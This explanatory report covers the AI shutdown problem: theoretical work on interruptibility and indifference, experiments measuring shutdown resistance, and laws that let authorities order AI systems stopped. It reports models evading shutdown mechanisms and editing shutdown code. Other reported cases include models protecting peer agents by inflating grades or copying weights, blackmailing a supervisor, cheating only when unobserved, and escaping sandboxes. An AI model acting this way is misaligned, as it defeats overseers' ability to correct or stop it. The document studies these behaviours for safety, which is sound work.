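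The proofs also require some interruptions to fail at random while the agent is learning. If a person always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn what was outside. The chance that an interruption works can approach 100% as learning continues, but an operator facing a real emergency would want it to be 100% from the start.

An agent that ignores interruptions won't prepare for them either. Preparation matters in cases like the accounts agent's half-finished file move. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is shut down at 2 a.m. every night and should leave its work in good order beforehand. They suggest that getting an agent to do this may need a completely different solution.

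#### Testing different algorithms

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory and tested it in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
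|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action it would have chosen | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

An evolution strategy tries many variations of an agent and keeps those that earn the most reward. It accounts for anything that affects the total reward, so the agent learns to avoid both whisky and interruptions. Q-learning doesn't account for the effects of either, which makes the agent easy to interrupt but also keeps it from learning that it is damaging itself.

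The difference depends on the objective that an algorithm satisfies once learning has finished. Earlier researchers had suggested that it depended on whether the algorithm learns about the behaviour it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible behaviour, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt found that this distinction doesn't predict the result, because one version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning.

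Their most troubling result came from a test in which a supervisor first simulated what the agent would do. The agent could complete a real task honestly for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw for 3. If it exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3. Q-learning agents tried to cheat in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor caught them every time. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced agents that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task.

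It is unclear how far these results apply to agents built on language models. Developers commonly train these agents with methods that adjust behaviour directly to increase reward, and Orseau and Armstrong left the question open for that family of methods. Such an agent can also read an e-mail announcing its shutdown and plan accordingly, even if nobody interrupted it in training.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

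Another approach is to pay the agent for what it loses. Stuart Armstrong proposed giving an agent a compensatory reward when people interrupt it, and in 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the idea to make a broad class of agents indifferent to shutdown. This is called utility indifference. If the accounts agent expects 100 points from carrying on and 0 after a shutdown, the designers add 100 points to the shutdown outcome:

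compensation = expected score from carrying on − expected score after shutdown

The agent now expects 100 points whether or not it is stopped, so it gains nothing by disabling its switch or by protecting it. If repairing a broken switch loses the agent 1 point, it won't repair it. If deleting the "stop" file from the shared folder earns it a hundredth of a point for tidiness, it will delete the file.

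Thorstad lists what Soares and colleagues required of a corrigible agent: it should tolerate or assist attempts to correct it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Indifference gives an agent no reason to meet the last two requirements. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. By contrast, the less confident accounts agent in the Off-Switch Game would give up to 6 points to keep a faultless manager in control.

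The compensation also has to rise with what the agent stands to lose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a simulation to show the danger of a fixed reward for good behaviour. A learner, called the child, earned one reward for itself and another for meeting requests from a supervisor, called the mother, who could interrupt it but whom it could switch off. Leaving her on was worthwhile only if the reward for meeting a request was at least about 82% of the learner's own reward. When the researchers raised the learner's own reward enough, in every run of the versions labelled "stop" it often switched her off, but it almost never did so in those labelled "correction".

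### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to establish how hard it is in general to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

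Thorstad sets out one of them. Suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, with a 50% chance that someone presses it, or interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5, lowering the chance is worth 9, and raising it is worth 1. The agent will therefore lower the chance, and would give up as much as 4 in value to do so. If it valued shutdown more than carrying on, it would try to get someone to press the button. Only an agent that preferred neither outcome would have no reason to interfere.

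The theorem doesn't need numerical values. Most of its six assumptions are standard consistency conditions, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

Thorstad objects that an agent might prefer to carry on in general, yet prefer to shut down once somebody has asked it to. Thorstad's example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it than drop it, but would rather obey when told to drop it. For an agent, the request is evidence that carrying on could do harm. And if the agent cares about people's wishes, defying a request is worse for it than carrying on when nobody has objected.

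This is a fair criticism of a model that leaves out the request. But it assumes that the agent's trust in the person's judgement, or its desire to obey, outweighs its desire to finish what it is doing. Neth's Rob trusted Alice and still ignored her answer when it thought she might be mistaken. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

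#### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. In a ten-minute run, such an agent would rather collect five coins than four, but it would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take the first if it pays a dollar more, but someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to rank them after the dollar is added. Similarly, an agent that can't rank long runs against short ones would have no reason to pay for a longer run. If blocking the shutdown button costs a coin, the agent is a coin poorer whether the run is long or short.

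Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained agents in this way. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers used a reward called DReST to encourage agents to choose randomly between short and long runs, while collecting as many coins as possible in whichever run they chose. They then measured two things:

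- Neutrality is −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each run length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time, about 0.47 for one that chooses 90% long runs, and 0 for one that always chooses the same length.
- Usefulness is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

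The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that the usefulness measure leaves out the benefits of a longer run. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent would choose the long run and collect 100 coins, while a perfectly neutral agent would choose each half the time and collect 50.5 on average. The neutral agent would still get the maximum usefulness score, because it collects as many coins as possible for each run length. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

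The tax might be smaller outside a grid. An agent working for a company can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, since people could stop it early or leave it running whatever it does. It would then compare how well its possible actions do at each length, and would seldom need to choose at random between a short run and a long one. But the grid results can't show how large the tax would be for an agent like the accounts agent, some of whose jobs are worthless unless finished.

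### Giving an agent the goal of shutting down

Conitzer explores the opposite approach, which others had also suggested, of making shutdown the agent's main goal. Its second goal is to do useful work if it can't shut down. A weak agent can't reach its off switch, so it does the work, while a dangerously capable one reaches the switch and shuts itself down. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

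The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The agent works in the inner one, which is deliberately a little weak, and the off switch is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. Any worrying ability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could create a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as it is visited. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the internet, or the ability to manipulate people into visiting the site, could then achieve its main goal of being shut down. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could provide another exit for agents capable of manipulation.

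If the scheme had worked as intended in OpenAI's July 2026 test, the agents would have shut down as soon as they reached the internet, without staff having to notice the escape or decide what to do. This is the scheme's main advantage over the Off-Switch Game, which needs a human who can recognise the danger and is willing to give up a useful system.

The scheme would work only if the agents really wanted to shut down and had the right version of that goal. An agent that wanted only to press the button might gather resources to make sure the button had been pressed. One that wanted only to stop existing might blow up the world to do so. Conitzer suggests giving agents the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on anything else. Training may not instil that goal exactly. A language model with a strong habit of completing every task might postpone its shutdown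 until it had finished the second goal, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way.

People could also defeat the scheme. If an agent shut itself down, its owner would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start it again. After several rounds, the agent might be dangerous before it could reach the switch. An agent might also find the exit only after people had depended on it for years. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an agent either finds immediately or never finds.

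Conitzer sketches a proof that people following the scheme would never create a dangerous agent. Suppose for simplicity that ability is a single number, that agents become dangerous at 100, and that they can escape the inner sandbox at 60. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous agent could also have escaped the inner sandbox at some lower level of ability.
- Developers test an agent between 60 and 100 before they build anything stronger.
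- That agent immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

If developers went straight from 50 to 110, they would get no warning. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company would have to stop developing a product that has done nothing except switch itself off. Conitzer presents the scheme as an additional failsafe and warns against relying on it alone. Even if the designers overlook one dangerous ability, an agent might develop another first and shut itself down in time.

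### What training teaches about new situations

All these proposals depend on what an agent learns in training and whether that carries over to situations outside its training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), whose argument Thorstad reconstructs, are pessimistic about this. They assume that an agent might have learned any goal that fits its training, and that all such goals are equally likely.

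Suppose the agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For every goal that would make it prefer shutdown, there is another that fits the training equally well but swaps the rewards of the two states. If the agent cares enough about the future, it would prefer to carry on under this second goal. The chance that the agent prefers shutdown is therefore at most about half, and it falls as the agent gets more such states to choose from.

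Thorstad replies with the example of a person who finds an unattended albino snake. The person has never been in this situation and could do many things, including stealing the snake or using it to frighten children. Nobody would conclude from this that the person is unlikely to walk away, because people apply what they already know about theft and snakes. Current AI models also generalise from their training, though imperfectly, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

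The assumption that all goals are equally likely seems far too pessimistic for these models. But we can't predict how models will respond to shutdown just from knowing that they generalise. A model trained to finish every task could apply that training to a stop request and keep working, just as easily as it could apply training to obey. Thorstad agrees that it may be sensible to include plenty of shutdown requests in training. Perez concluded in October 2026 that engineers had made real progress on resistance to shutdown but had no robust solution. We can use theory to identify what would give an agent a reason to resist, but we need tests to find out whether a particular model resists.

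## Tests of whether current models accept being shut down

An agent has a reason to resist being stopped before it finishes its task. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models act on that reason, mostly by giving a model an ordinary task and then interrupting it. They have recorded resistance in 0% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, the wording of its instructions, and what the researchers count as resistance.

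### The Palisade experiments

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models simple maths problems to solve on an isolated computer. A model had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through, a message warned that running it again would shut the computer down.

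A model that accepted the shutdown would run the command anyway and leave the work unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown mechanism and went on to answer more problems. Hesitating or looking at the mechanism was not enough.

When their instructions didn't mention shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted being shut down in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think a shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt that task.

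Palisade then asked the models, in the user's message, to allow themselves to be shut down. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the models should allow this even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade gave shutdown priority over every other instruction in the message.

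Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports almost the opposite result for that last wording, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97%. The difference probably comes from where the instruction appeared. Palisade found more resistance when it put the instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. This is odd because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

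In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, a participant reproduced Palisade's basic result by running its code 100 times on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs, despite an instruction in the system prompt to allow it. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs, and the difference could be due to chance.

All these rates describe models from 2025, and their developers have since released successors.

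### Self-preservation, unfinished work or confusion

There are three main explanations for the resistance. The models might value their own survival. They might have learned in training to finish tasks and get past obstacles, including a shutdown. Or they might have been confused, because they were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the company's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations by changing the instructions. It used a similar environment and a stricter measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run the fatal command immediately, so even pausing to save its answers counted as a failure. Each version ran 1,000 times:

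| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---:|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The BlueDot project repeated this test on o4-mini and found no resistance in 100 runs.

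The last two rows of the table are hard to explain by self-preservation. A model that valued its survival should have resisted more when it faced deletion, and still resisted after handing in its maths. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it was trying to finish the task. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its work or avoid losing its progress.

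Some failures were misunderstandings about how to comply. Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning because it interpreted inaction as accepting the shutdown, but the researchers wanted it to run the command, so they added an explanation to the clearer instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda. It did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and it warned that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

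Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive. They also thought the models were trying to complete their tasks. In its plans for 2026, Palisade wrote that current training methods appear to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the resistance was due to confusion. Palisade had also told models that shutdown took priority, and some still resisted. Confusion also doesn't explain why the instruction worked less well in the system prompt. Gemini had remarked on how simple the problems were, as though they might be a trick, but Palisade found that harder problems made almost no difference. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, it also found that wording less effective than its own.

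A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that a clear instruction might outweigh a model's reason to resist shutdown without removing that reason. An agent that accepts shutdown because of such an instruction could still resist a spending limit or an approval gate for the same reason, since the instruction doesn't mention them.

Another participant replied that working out how to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay running. The experiments show only the first, which fits Palisade's explanation. If models are confused, developers can mostly fix the problem with better wording, but if training has taught them to push past obstacles, developers need to change the training.

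Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's work that AI systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm. The work was a single study of a single task. Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Finally, Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models it tested by telling them how to comply.

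This is a reasonable reading of the results when models were given an explicit instruction. It is less reassuring for a company that forgets to include one, because GPT-5 and o3 were among the models that resisted shutdown about nine times in ten without it. Thorstad agrees that developers should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them.

### Robots, replacements and other agents

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* moved the test to a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog, received images from its camera and was assigned to patrol a room. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. After the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes interfered with the shutdown, for example by changing the code that controlled it.

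The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with a physical robot dog and 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. The shutdown button relied on software that the model could edit, unlike a switch that cuts the power.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models judge their own replacement. They gave the models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model considered the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role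 but replacing it in the second.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning. Newer models were not always more consistent, as the rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 but 61.3% for GPT-5.2. Models often cited switching costs when defending the old system and dismissed them when promoting the new one. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close, and longer reasoning usually reduced it.

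Migliarini and colleagues call this bias self-preservation, but a model could also be playing its assigned role, much as a salesperson recommends whichever product they have to sell. The models did not face replacement themselves, and none had to prevent a shutdown. Whatever causes the bias, the results are still a good reason not to let an AI system decide on its own replacement.

Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on experiments by Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California in which one agent's work could lead to another's shutdown. In some scenarios, the agent graded the other's performance, and a low grade would mean shutdown. Some models inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other agent's weights to another server. They did so more often if they had a record of working well with that agent.

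Potter and colleagues suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling "AI solidarity". Later experiments with four models favour the first explanation, because the models protected a human employee who would be dismissed for a low grade about as much as they protected an AI agent. Under either explanation, the effect is similar for a company that uses one agent to supervise another, because a lenient supervisor may hide the evidence that should trigger a stop.

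### Interrupting ordinary software work

The largest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work. It then gave each session, up to that point, to seven models and recorded what each model did next. It used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains recordings of developers working with coding agents.

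The request had six versions, including a plain request to stop, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget. The researchers inserted each version at ten points in every session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator.

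With the signature check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Most failures came from three Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The other four models failed to stop in at most 1.1% of tests on any collection, and they stopped every time on SWE-chat.

The researchers also ran a smaller test without the check, so that the model received only unsigned text. In a separate test, they hid a stop order in files and other data that the agent read during its work. A model should ignore such an order, because anyone could have written it. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

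| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

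Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro readily obeyed genuine requests to stop, but it also obeyed most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a hidden request, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. A company could therefore make an agent look more obedient by making it easier for a stranger to shut down. If the accounts agent stops whenever it reads an order to stop, a malicious invoice could halt the company's payments.

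A signature check makes this trade-off less severe, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had used the signature to confirm that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair.

That fits the task-completion explanation, as do many of the other reasons the models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the models said the request seemed suspicious in 38.6% of failures, put the task first in 22.0%, and cited nearly finished work in 5.4%. On SWE-bench, they gave no explanation in about half of failures. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort these reasons and warn that a stated reason doesn't establish the real one.

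The wording also affected whether models stopped. In Terminal-Bench tests without the signature check, models ignored the overseer's emergency halt 3.1% of the time and the budget warning 31.1% of the time, even though the warning told them to cease all activity. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning by trying to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out. An operator who wants an agent to stop should probably avoid a message that could sound like a deadline.

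In the tests without the check, 77% of the responses that failed to stop neither refused nor postponed the request, and the agent carried on. Watching only for explicit refusals would therefore have missed most of the failures. Other failures were almost accidental, such as the 18.5% on SWE-chat in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

These rates are much lower than Palisade's, but the difference is weak evidence of progress. In Palisade's test, a model could stay running by tampering with a mechanism inside its own environment. Biyani and colleagues only asked a model to choose its next action and blocked any commands it proposed. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol by the time they published.

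### Developers' rules and their own tests

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. Claude may object openly or decline to take part in a task, but it should not use deception or sabotage to avoid a shutdown.

In the 2025 versions of its counterpart, the Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals in their own right. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what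 people want.

Both documents give a model good reason to obey a genuine request to stop, but the accounts agent can't use them to tell whether a particular message comes from its manager or from someone else using the manager's display name. The agent's owner has to provide a way to check.

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no separate shutdown test, but several tests measure whether the model accepts other restrictions. In one test, after a second AI system blocked an action as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another, Sol looked for a way around a barrier such as a denied login in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

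After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard security problems would attack a decoy outside their assigned target. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra would respect every limit in real use.

Simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute give some support to that caution. In difficult security exercises with simulated internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet. When the rules explicitly prohibited using the internet, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. As with shutdown, a clear instruction prevented most of the bad behaviour but not all of it.

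Anthropic's recent assessments are mostly favourable but quite general. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the company's constitution more closely than Sonnet 4.6 did.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-running attempts to evade oversight. It found incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in these the model was trying to complete a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't meant to reach. Monitoring real use doesn't depend on an invented scenario, but it can only find evasion that the monitors recognise.

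### From the laboratory to deployment

A model that passes every shutdown test may still sometimes fail to stop. If it accepts shutdown in all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 successful tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if a provider's agents received 100,000 requests to stop each day, they would ignore about 300 of them.

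This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The model might behave differently in tests, because models often recognise them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

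The Palisade scenario may have made models behave worse when they recognised it as a test, whereas people usually worry that they will behave better. A model that thinks it has to solve a puzzle may resist a shutdown that it would accept in ordinary use. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply immediately, the model questioned in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures when it was instructed in advance to comply, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

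More realistic tests should help with both problems. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was about 95% for SWE-bench and 98% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% the judges gave real transcripts. The request to stop was a strong clue, since the average for the SWE-chat sessions was 43% before it appeared. These are the judges' estimates, and the model under test may notice different things.

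Reading a model's reasoning may become a less useful check. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a test finds no mention in Astra's reasoning of being evaluated or of wanting to avoid a shutdown, that is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been for earlier models.

Most of these experiments also begin after someone has decided to stop the system. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, Claude 4 learned from fictional e-mails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was contrived, but a test consisting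 only of a stop request could not have detected this behaviour.

A company can adapt the ShutdownMod method to its own agents. It could replay last month's sessions of the accounts agent, insert stop requests from the manager and from strangers, and see which requests the agent obeys. The company would learn more about its own agent this way than from an average across software tasks, especially if it repeated the test after every change of model. But the replay would show only how the agent responds to the requests. To find out whether payments stop, the company would also have to revoke the agent's credentials and end its program in a realistic trial.

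## Who may order an AI system stopped

A company that has rehearsed stopping its AI system may still fail to do so when needed. It may think the danger is exaggerated or not know that the system is harming people elsewhere. Someone outside the company then needs the authority to order a stop. To use that authority, officials have to know who may give the order and to whom, what evidence they need, and who can review the order afterwards.

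Lawmakers can impose a duty to be able to stop, which requires a company to build a switch and keep it working. They can also create a power to order a stop, which lets an official or a judge require the company to use the switch. Neither is much use alone. In June 2026 Anthropic could already cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government had no power designed for the purpose and used one from export-control law. An official with the power to order the accounts agent stopped could not get it stopped if nobody at the company knew how to end a job.

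### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed forty laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding stop provisions in only seven. Most of the seven deal with suspending a service or revoking permission to use a system, not with shutting down the running system. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations.

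Only three of the laws apply to a system already in operation. The first, the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but no public authority can order anyone to use it. The organisation running the system decides whether it has reason to suspend use. Authorities can order a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, and may allow up to 15 working days for this. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

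South Korea's rules are nearly the reverse. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

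Perez doubts that the Korean power could work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no particular institution is responsible for it. Spreading the power lets the agency that notices a danger act without having to persuade another agency, but each agency might also wait for another to act.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, has the most complete division of responsibilities that Perez found. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall.

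No law in force covers the servers that run an agent's program, the chips, or the power supply. A regulator with authority only over the AI provider could have the model behind the accounts agent cut off, but could not make the bank cancel payments it had already accepted. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a stop at each point where someone can halt an agent, emergency authority over the infrastructure, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence they need.

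Courts can stop a system without any special AI law. In Perez's study of incidents, 28 of the 41 court-ordered stops were based on public law, which governs what government bodies may do. In 2022, for instance, a court suspended facial recognition in São Paulo's metro stations. Courts are especially important when the government itself runs the system, as it does with the benefits system. Ministers wanted Robodebt to continue, so giving a minister the power to shut down dangerous AI would have done little for its victims.

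### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a duty and a power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

#### Which companies it covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers such a system only if the company offers it to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

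The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so it had earned nothing in the previous year. If regulators applied the test to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January. CISA could presumably fix this by counting a company's models together.

The thresholds would also exclude the benefits system, which costs far less than $100 million to develop, and the company that owns the accounts agent. They might cover the provider of the agent's model, and an order against that provider could then halt the agent along with thousands of others.

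#### What companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the government has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

The third would not have spared Anthropic's other users in June, because a company can suspend only the users it can identify.

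CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated response when there is credible evidence that an incident may occur. The possible measures are slowing the system or limiting its users and computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to take into account the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The final rules might not include a graduated response, since CISA would only have to consider it.

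#### What would count as an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
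- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All but the second can occur before anyone is hurt, which makes early action possible, but they are very broad. Models in the ShutdownMod tests sometimes postponed a genuine request to stop. If regulators treated that as interference, a provider whose agents postponed such requests 300 times a day would have 300 incidents to report every day, and any one of them could justify an order. The main limit on the Secretary would then be the requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

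The definition is narrow in that it covers only incidents that have already occurred outside structured testing. Strong evidence that one will happen tomorrow is not enough for an order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied.

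The government could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped. The bill excludes both red-teaming and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming, a search for weaknesses by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define the other term. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may explain the gap.

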